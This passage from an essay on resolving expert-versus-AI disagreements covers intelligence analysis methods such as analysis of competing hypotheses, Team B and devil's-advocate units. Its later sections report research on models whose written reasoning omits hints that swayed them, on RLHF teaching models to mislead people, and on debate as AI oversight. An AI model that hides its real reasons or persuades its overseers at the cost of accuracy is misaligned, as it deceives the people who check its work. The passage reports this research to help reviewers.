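Carver defended the compromise by arguing that the communists' failure to follow up the Tet Offensive, their surprise attack across South Vietnam in January 1968, showed that the agreed figures were about right. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysis, also defended it, calling the evidence for the higher total "spongy". But weak evidence is a reason to give a wide range with low confidence, and the drafters gave no current figure for the self-defence forces. Adams's total never reached the estimate's readers, even though, according to a later CIA account, he took part in the drafting and put his case to most of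 the senior officers responsible for analysis of the war.

### Checking the assumptions

Assumptions are harder to find than missing documents because people seldom mention what they take for granted. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook for analysts, recommends checking key assumptions. The analysts write down their conclusion and everything that must be true for it to hold, including assumptions nobody has stated. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, whether it still holds, and what would show that it doesn't. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion depends on and look for evidence about them. Unlike devil's advocacy, this method doesn't require anyone to argue a case they don't believe.

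MACV's old figure of 100,000–120,000 for guerrillas and other irregulars depended on the assumption that their number had barely changed since early 1962. Adams noted that US agencies did no research on that number from then until September 1966, although the war had grown enormously. Anyone who had written down the assumption that the number had held steady would have had trouble defending it.

The two sides can list their assumptions separately. An assumption that one side relies on and the other rejects is a likely cause of the disagreement. Assumptions that appear on both lists are also worth checking, since a shared belief that Iraq still had banned weapons was a major cause of the mistaken 2002 intelligence estimate.

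The check takes little effort and very likely helps in some cases, but there is little evidence of how often. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* that agencies have adopted most such techniques because they look sensible, and have rarely tested them.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Alternative analysis is deliberate work on explanations other than the one an organisation favours. Its best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer worried that analysts settle on an explanation early and then collect support for it. ACH makes them go through the evidence item by item and compare each item with every explanation. It has eight steps:

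1. List the possible explanations, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. Work across each row, rating how well the evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart.
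5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the least against it ranks first.
6. See whether the ranking would change if a few important items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations that would support or undermine them.

Suppose that a ship is carrying vacuum pumps, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. (The case is invented.)

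| Evidence | Enrichment plant | Food factory | Illegal resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manifest lists vacuum pumps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The ship switched off its tracking signal | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A photograph suggests the pumps are too small for enrichment | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| An informant links the buyer to the nuclear programme | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| The exporter sold the same model to a dairy last year | −1 | 2 | 0 |
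| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−3** | **−1** |

The manifest fits all three explanations equally well, so the analyst removes it in step 4. Illegal resale ranks first. If the photograph is misleading and the analyst drops its row, the enrichment plant ties with illegal resale at −1, so the most useful thing to find out is how big the pumps are.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. Resale ranks first mainly because little of the evidence bears on it, and all three explanations get the same score if the analyst also counts the positive ratings. Mandel and colleagues object that ignoring support makes no sense for most intelligence questions. A single inconsistent fact seldom refutes a claim about what is in a particular ship, whereas one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

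A reviewer may find the individual ratings more useful than the totals. If the expert and the model each fill in the matrix separately and differ only on the informant's row, the reviewer knows to examine that row. Heuer thought that ACH could clarify differences of opinion in this way, but Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, found little evidence that it does.

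The totals can even create a disagreement between analysts who agree about the evidence. In an example adapted from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five facts count mildly against explanation A and three facts count more strongly against B. All three give A a total of −5. The first rates each fact against B as −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which makes a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives B a total of −3 and ranks B first. Their rankings differ only because they mean different things by "highly inconsistent", the label for −2.

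### What the tests of ACH found

The two papers by Mandel, Dhami and their co-authors report the same experiment, so neither independently confirms the other. Fifty British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience took part. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of training in ACH and had to use it. The others could work as they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and how common each trait was in each tribe. Bayes' rule combines this information. If each trait is independent of the others within a tribe,

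$$P(\text{tribe} \mid \text{traits}) \propto P(\text{tribe}) \times P(\text{trait}_1 \mid \text{tribe}) \times \dots \times P(\text{trait}_{12} \mid \text{tribe}).$$

This gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
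| Average sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between analysts' ratings of how useful each fact was and its actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. The differences in error and in the sums could be due to chance. ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which facts were informative, but those who recognised them best were no more accurate than the rest of the ACH group.

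Ignoring the population shares may explain some of this. Multiplying only the 12 trait probabilities makes the Acanda the likeliest tribe, just ahead of the Conda. But the Acanda are only 5% of the population, which makes them the least likely answer overall. An analyst could therefore weigh every trait correctly and still choose the wrong tribe. ACH has no step for considering how common each explanation is.

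The trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as instructed, while 19 added up evidence for and against. Nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

Defenders of ACH can reply that real intelligence problems don't come with complete lists of explanations and exact percentages, and that ACH is meant to rank explanations, not assign them probabilities. Mandel and colleagues also checked the rankings and found no significant difference. They see no reason why a method that fails on a well-defined problem should succeed on a messier one, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The task supplied all the explanations and gave nobody an early favourite, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of neglected explanations or let go of a first idea.

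Other studies come closer to testing that, but they offer the defenders little support. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 24 people in which ACH reduced bias towards an initial favourite among those without analytic experience but not among those with it. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2020), neither group showed the expected bias, and participants using ACH did not apply it properly. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) partly answered the complaint about tidy problems by giving 227 people evidence of varying reliability. ACH did not make their probabilities more consistent with one another.

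On this evidence, an organisation shouldn't let an ACH total settle a disagreement. The matrix may still be worth drawing to find where the expert and the AI disagree, provided someone also asks how common each explanation is. Asking how likely the evidence would be if an explanation were true, as the British defence ministry's handbook does, is better than rating whether the two are consistent.

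### Tracing an AI assessment to its sources

All five causes can also make an expert and a model disagree. Two are quick to test. The reviewer can ask the model the question under each definition, and can ask for a probability instead of a recommendation, since a recommendation to inspect a ship also depends on a judgment about which error is worse. Differences over evidence, sources and assumptions take more work to test.

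The reviewer starts by splitting the AI assessment into separate claims and opening the source for each. "The ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear plant" contains at least two claims, one about the pumps and one about their destination, and the manifest may support only the first. A link next to a sentence doesn't show that the source supports it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made when it answered medical questions with web search. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer can only tell by reading the sources.

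The reviewer should also follow each source back to its origin. Five news articles that repeat one agency report are one piece of evidence, but a model that cites all five may count them as five. If a claim has no source, the reviewer should mark it as the model's inference or background knowledge. The claim may be true, but nobody can check its basis.

Next, the reviewer compares the evidence each side had. The analyst may have spoken to the informant or know something too secret to enter into the system, and the model may have searched thousands of shipping records that the analyst never opened. The reviewer should give each side the documents it lacked, without the other side's conclusions, and ask both again. If the two answers then match, the disagreement came from the difference in evidence. If they still differ, the reviewer can rule that cause out.

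### Running the model again without the disputed evidence

A reviewer can find out how much a disputed report affected a model's assessment by running the question several times with the report and several times without it, each time in a new session, and comparing the average answers. This is hard to do with a human analyst, who can't forget having read the report.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a nuclear cargo at 70% on average. Its estimate is 66% without the informant's report, 64% without an intercepted phone call, and 22% without both. Either piece of evidence is enough to keep the estimate high, so removing only one at a time understates their importance. The reviewer now has to find out whether the caller got the story from the informant. If so, the model in effect has one source, and the analyst who distrusts that informant has a strong case.

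To test whether the model's assessment depends on a disputed report, the reviewer has to remove every copy and summary along with the report itself, or the model will still have its contents. Deleting documents cannot remove what the model learned in training, so if the case was in the news, changing the names and dates may help. To test an assumption, the reviewer can leave the evidence unchanged and tell the model to assume the opposite.

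These runs show what an answer depends on, but an answer may depend on the right things and still be wrong. If the informant is reliable, a large drop in the estimate when the informant's report is removed is no reason to reject the original 70%.

### Why asking the model for its reasons is not enough

Asking the model why it gave an answer would be much quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete, even if it writes out its reasoning before answering, as many models do. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the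 hint was on average longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so reviewers can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

That example is worryingly relevant to a disagreement with an expert. If the prompt mentioned the analyst's view, the model may have adopted that view and then produced an argument about the cargo.

Reliance on a simple hint is the hardest to detect, though, because a model can use the hint without any visible working. When the evaluation group METR (2025) tested hints that took several steps to work out, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the models' reasoning almost always revealed that they had used them. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about a long calculation than about the influence of a simple hint in the prompt.

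Another easy test is to reverse the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Models sometimes answered yes both times, or no both times, with a plausible argument for each answer. This happened in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. These models are now old, and the rates evidently vary widely between models.

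Experts' explanations can also be incomplete, and Graham's defence of the 300,000 ceiling was worse than incomplete. But a reviewer can test a model's account, unlike an expert's, by running the model again. The model's stated reasons are still useful as a list of things to test. If the model cites the informant's report but its answer stays at 70% when the report is removed, the reviewer should keep looking for what the answer rests on.

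### Using language models to find rival explanations

A language model can also suggest explanations that neither side has considered, and there is some evidence from medicine that this helps. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), 20 doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases. Doctors who could use search engines and standard medical resources included the right diagnosis in 44% of cases. Those who could also use a specialised language model included it in 52%. The model alone included it in 59%, so the doctors left out some of its correct suggestions.

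Asking one model for more and more ideas soon stops being useful. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), a model generated 4,000 research ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Explanations for a shipment are a different kind of idea, but a reviewer should expect similar repetition and would probably gain more from asking a different model or a colleague from another field. The expert should list explanations before seeing the model's, for the same reason that experts should record their first judgments unaided.

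Weighing the explanations is a separate skill. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models infer a traveller's preferences from a series of flight choices. Most models improved little after the first choice, whereas a program applying Bayes' rule kept improving. Training the models to imitate that program improved their performance on this task and others. A reviewer using a model to fill in a matrix of evidence and explanations can avoid relying on it to weigh them by asking, in a separate session for each cell, how likely that piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. A spreadsheet can then multiply the likelihoods, as long as someone has first merged rows that come from the same source.

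## Assigning people to argue the other side

A reviewer who has traced a disagreement to one informant or one assumption still has to test how well each side's case withstands objections. People tend to attack the view they already doubt, so intelligence services sometimes order staff to argue against the favoured view. They have done this in three ways. A devil's advocate attacks the favoured view and need not offer a better one. A rival team gets the same evidence as the regular analysts and writes its own assessment. A standing unit investigates explanations that the regular analysts consider too unlikely to spend time on.

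### Israel's review unit

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA judged in its daily bulletin that a military adventure "now would be suicidal" for Syria's president. Marchio (2023) reprints this line and several like it in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had also failed to anticipate the attack. It later created a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite view", to challenge its own analysts.

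Three Israeli authors with access to Aman's internal documents published a history of the unit in 2023, which the Israeli research institute INSS reviewed in *Intelligence Supervision*. They found that analysts often write their claims too vaguely for anyone to challenge. They also write that a unit whose job is to unsettle people strains its relations with them, and may lose its place in the discussions where its criticism would matter. They judge that the unit's effectiveness has depended heavily on how much the head of Aman trusted the head of the unit.

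In September 2023, Israel's leaders widely believed that Hamas was deterred. *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel article relaying a Channel 12 report, describes four attempts by the unit's head to dispute this. He circulated notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and repeated his argument the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. Hamas attacked on 7 October.

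This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had a strong incentive to remember his warnings as clear. If the two notes went to all the senior decision-makers, as he wrote, many people could confirm what was in them. The quoted passages predict a confrontation, but not an invasion on the scale of 7 October. A fair judgment of the unit would also require knowing how often it had warned of wars that did not happen, because a unit whose job is to disagree will sometimes be right by luck.

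The official contrarian's role may not explain why the leaders ignored the warning. A sergeant in an Israeli signals intelligence unit, who had no such role, also warned by email of an attack, and a lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to IDA, a US defence research institute.

### Team B

The best-known rival team came from outside the intelligence agencies. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for a competing analysis of Soviet strategic weapons. According to Marchio, the CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Three "B teams" worked alongside the analysts who were writing the official estimate. The teams on missile accuracy and air defences worked constructively and without publicity. The third, which people now call "Team B", studied the much broader question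 of Soviet aims.

Bush and a committee of the advisory board chose the members. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the team. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists among those present Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham, the officer who had defended the low count of communist forces in Vietnam. Paul Warnke, an arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, complained that the panel lacked "a diversity of views". According to Gil's *A New Academic Debate*, academics made the same charge within weeks of the report. The team concluded that the Soviets were seeking military superiority. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*, later wrote that, given the assumptions its members started with, it was "not surprising that it came up with more ominous findings".

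Cahn (1993), in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment*, compared Team B's judgments with what happened, and some did badly. The team expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have one anyway. A team that counts missing evidence in its favour can't lose an argument, so an adjudicator can't treat its winning as a sign that it is right.

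The team's criticism of method was stronger than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to the exercise, cites the team's complaints about rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each Soviet weapon in isolation. It argues that some of these faults persist. The complaints can be fair even if the team's bomber forecast was wrong.

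Marchio describes the report as a polemic meant to discredit the regular analysts, and it quickly leaked. Richards Heuer, who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, said the name Team A/Team B reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare". The US government's handbook for analysts still recommends the technique under that name.

### The Red Cell and the law of 2004

On the evening after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director, George Tenet, decided to form a small group of contrarians, which became the Red Cell. The blog Isegoria gives his instructions as "Tell me things others don't" and his aim as making senior officials uncomfortable. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that the group consisted mostly of CIA analysts and covered terrorism at first, then most regions and subjects. Analysts from other agencies have served in it temporarily.

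The Red Cell's papers are meant to provoke thought, not to give the agency's considered view, so the writers don't have to show that an idea is likely. By 13 March 2003, a week before the invasion of Iraq, the group had reached report number 107, on the possibility of Saddam Hussein going into exile. He didn't go, but the paper may still have been worth writing, since a 5% possibility should fail to occur 19 times out of 20. This also makes the Red Cell hard to evaluate. Marchio calls it a success but doesn't count the judgments it changed.

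The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (U.S. Congress, 2004) made the idea a legal duty. It requires the director of national intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis, also called "red-team analysis" in the law, and to give a named person or office responsibility for ensuring that intelligence agencies carry out such analysis of the information and conclusions in their products "as appropriate". A separate provision requires regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who had no part in producing it. The reviewers should check, among other things, whether a product includes alternative analyses where appropriate.

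So the law doesn't require a devil's advocate for every report, and it lets agencies decide what "appropriate" means. An agency could comply by adding a paragraph of alternatives that nobody had considered seriously.

### Assigned and sincere critics in experiments

The main experimental evidence for assigning critics is a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. It found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry (in which the critic also proposes a rival plan) both improved on taking an expert's advice. That comparison is similar to the choice between reviewing an AI assessment and accepting it as it stands.

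The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants used a computer to discuss compensation for an injury with what they thought were three other people. All the participants favoured a low sum, below $150,000. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted the messages, so the arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts.

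People who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it matters if a group knows what the devil's advocate believes. Participants either didn't know the advocate's own opinion, knew it was the opposite of the assigned argument, or knew it matched. They then listed solutions to a management problem. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three versions, even the one in which participants knew the advocate believed the argument the experimenter had assigned.

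The two lines of research are compatible because Schwenk compared having a critic with having none, whereas Nemeth compared two kinds of critic. Nemeth's results also don't show how often a devil's advocate leads a group to the wrong answer, because she measured thoughts and solutions, and an award for pain and suffering has no correct answer.

Later experiments came closer to that. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three. Groups whose members disagreed from the start were less likely to look only for information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups a hiring decision in which members had to pool what they knew to find the best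 candidate. Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate almost never found the best one. Groups that initially disagreed found the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong.

The hiring result suggests that a disagreement between an expert and an AI can be a useful reason to look again, whichever seems more convincing. But the experiment used only people, and it worked largely by making them discuss more intensely. An adjudicator who reads two answers on a screen may benefit much less from the disagreement.

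### Why an assigned critic is easy to dismiss, and why to assign one anyway

Nemeth's explanation is that there is little point in engaging with someone who is playing a part, because you can't change their mind. Listeners also don't know how much of the argument an assigned critic believes. A sincere dissenter risks something by speaking up, which suggests the objection is serious.

US intelligence officials raised similar objections in 1974. After the surprise of the previous year, Colby wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and his staff asked senior officials how it might work. According to Marchio, some feared that role-playing would push a critic towards more extreme positions. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a rival view that the analysts had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who had given in to the military over the Vietnam figures, wrote that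 it was rash to assume that majorities are always wrong.

Their objections are good, but they apply mainly when sincere dissenters are available. Carver himself agreed that papers needed particular care when they were nearly unanimous or when a mistake could be disastrous. If every analyst believes that an attack is unlikely, an organisation can't wait for one of them to change their mind. A person may also keep quiet about their doubts to protect their career, and an assignment gives them permission to speak. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) reports that groups became less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned role may therefore help real disagreement be heard.

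In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

When an expert disagrees with an AI assessment, the organisation already has a sincere critic, and it should let the expert argue in their own name. It needs an assigned critic more when the expert and the AI agree, or when nobody has formed an independent judgment. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo was such a case, and an assigned critic would probably have started by asking to see the manifest.

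### A person assigned to argue against the AI

An AI system takes no offence, so criticising its assessment avoids some of the friction that troubled the Israeli unit, although the analyst who relied on the assessment may well be offended. The critic's main difficulty is technical. According to the history of the Israeli unit, reviewers are falling behind in technical skill while organisations place more trust in "quantification and automation". A critic who can't open the model's sources or rerun the model with a document removed can only make general remarks about hallucination, which apply equally to correct answers.

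A persuasive critic can also do harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 900. Suppose a critic attacks every AI assessment and persuades the adjudicator to reverse 60% of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones. The table uses the version in which the expert and the AI make independent errors, and it assumes the critic is equally persuasive in both groups.

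| Cases | AI wrong | Errors corrected | AI right | Errors created | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert disagrees with the AI | 85 | 51 | 135 | 7 | +44 |
| Expert agrees with the AI | 15 | 9 | 765 | 38 | −29 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 900 | 45 | +15 |

This critic is twelve times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but still lowers accuracy in cases where the expert and the AI agree, because nearly all of those answers are right. If the critic overturned 8% of right answers instead of 5%, arguing against every answer would reduce the total number of right answers by 12.

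When the expert and the AI agree, a critic's argument should lead only to a check, such as reading the manifest, and the adjudicator should change the answer only if the check finds a problem. When they disagree, a critic looks very useful, but the expert is already there to argue the other side, so much of that benefit doesn't require assigning anyone.

The critic can use a second AI system to look for mistakes. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise computer code written by other models. It caught more bugs than the people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Code is a favourable case because a reviewer can run it to see whether a supposed bug is real, whereas few claims about a foreign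 government's plans can be checked so directly.

### An AI assigned to argue against the expert

A language model can argue against an expert's judgment within seconds, at any hour, and without risk to its career. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model in groups that were making decisions with advice from another AI. In some groups the model challenged the AI's recommendation, and in others it challenged the majority's opinion. Groups showed signs of relying on the AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged the AI's recommendation. This is stronger evidence for using a model to keep people from accepting AI advice uncritically than for using one to challenge experts.

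A model can also make it easier for junior staff to disagree. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When a language model contributed counterarguments, everyone was more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, especially the junior members. However, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a group reached the right answer.

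The organisation also has to distinguish the AI's own assessments from arguments it was instructed to write. An assessment made before anyone has told the model what to conclude is evidence about the question, to the extent that the model has a good track record. The model would write an assigned argument whether the expert was right or wrong, so only the checkable facts in it, such as an overlooked document, count as evidence. Filing that argument as "the AI disagrees" records a disagreement that never existed.

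A simple precaution is to have the model argue in one session that the expert is right and in another that the expert is wrong, with the same documents and word limit. The adjudicator can then see how good an argument the model can make for each answer, and look for facts that appear in only one of the arguments.

### Judges who hear two models debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) also proposes having both sides argued. In AI debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Irving and his colleagues hoped that telling a lie would be harder than exposing one.

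The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that people who read arguments for two answers did no better than people who read none.

Longer, more interactive debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters and advisers had read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, and 74% of the time when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the errors after debates, the honest debater had made a mistake. In 52% of the errors with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters and advisers would make the first problem rarer and the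 second more common.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, presumably because a skilled debater can find more support for a true answer than for a false one.

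These large gains depend on the set-up. One debater always had the correct answer. The judges could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried more kinds of question, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. It also beat letting the judge answer unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

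A debate may therefore add little when the adjudicator can read the whole file in an hour, but it may help a lot with 5,000 pages of shipping records, provided that the debaters cite specific pages and someone checks them.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Facts about the world like these are closer to an intelligence question than facts about a story are. Judges who heard two AI advisers argue were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who spoke to one. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and 5 for sceptics, so debate seems to help least when the adjudicator has already taken a side.

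Persuasion is most dangerous when nobody argues the other side. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training models on human approval made them better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

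An AI assigned to argue against an expert can easily end up in the role of the single adviser in these experiments. The expert can reply, but an expert with ten minutes is badly matched against a model that can write three pages in one minute. An organisation could have a second session of the model argue the expert's side, with the expert correcting it. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the organisation would first need to try it on old cases, with the same adjudicators deciding some from the file alone and others after a debate.

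### Critics chosen for their conclusions, and challenges that change nothing

The commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons recommended openly contrarian groups in 2005, but added that they must not only "take a harder line", which it considered a flaw of Team B. An organisation can check its own critics for this flaw by recording what each has said on the question before they start, then counting how often their challenges raised or lowered an estimate. If every challenge makes the threat look bigger, the choice of critics probably determined the conclusion. It is a good sign if a critic sometimes reports that the original assessment held up.

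A few words in a language model's instructions can determine its conclusion, and nobody outside the session sees them. A manager who dislikes an assessment can ask the model for objections ten times and forward only the most damaging answer. The log should therefore include the instructions and every answer, and someone other than the manager should write the instructions.

Challenges that never change a judgment are harder to interpret, since the judgments may have been right. Officials who studied the idea in 1974 saw that managers were generally readiest to accept the forms of challenge least likely to affect the analysis, so those forms tend to survive. According to the history of the Israeli unit, such a unit succeeds by making analysts compete and spell out their assumptions, whether or not its own assessments turn out to be right. That may be the only practical measure of success when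 outcomes are known late, but a unit could meet it for decades without improving an estimate.

A stricter test uses old cases with known answers. The organisation mixes correct and incorrect assessments, assigns a critic to all of them, and compares how often the adjudicator changes each kind. If the adjudicator changes neither, the critic has no effect. If the adjudicator changes both equally often, the critic is persuasive but can't tell an incorrect assessment from a correct one.

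## Deciding between the two judgments or combining them

Once the critics have finished, somebody has to choose the answer the organisation will act on. It is best to settle who that is before a dispute arises, because afterwards everyone can see which side each arrangement would favour. If an analyst thinks a cargo is harmless but the AI rates it suspicious, there are five common ways to proceed.

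| Arrangement | What happens to the cargo case | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| The expert decides, with AI advice | The analyst reads the AI assessment and chooses | The analyst can tell when the AI is right |
| The AI's answer stands unless overridden | The cargo counts as suspicious unless the analyst gives written reasons | More than half of the overrides are right |
| A third party adjudicates | Someone else reads both cases and picks one, or gives a third answer | The adjudicator beats the break-even accuracy worked out earlier |
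| Cases are divided by type | A rule made in advance gives this kind of cargo to the analyst or to the AI | The organisation knows which of them is better at which cases |
| The judgments are merged | A formula turns two probabilities into one | Both probabilities are calibrated, and someone knows what evidence they share |

### When people have the last word

Most experiments have tested the first arrangement, in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. More than 95% of the combined systems used this arrangement. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. But they did worse, by 0.23, than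 whichever of the two was better alone.

That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers found both results using the same screen layout and an AI that was 73% accurate in both tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. At identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising wrong advice about it. If so, an organisation whose model is more accurate than its experts should be wary of letting them choose between their own judgment and the model's.

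Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because few researchers had tested the AI alone, so it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

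People have less to add when the model is stronger. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging human and AI answers got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect adjudicator would have reached 77.8%. When the AI's confidence was low, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%. The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions, as they rarely caught the AI's errors.

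### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

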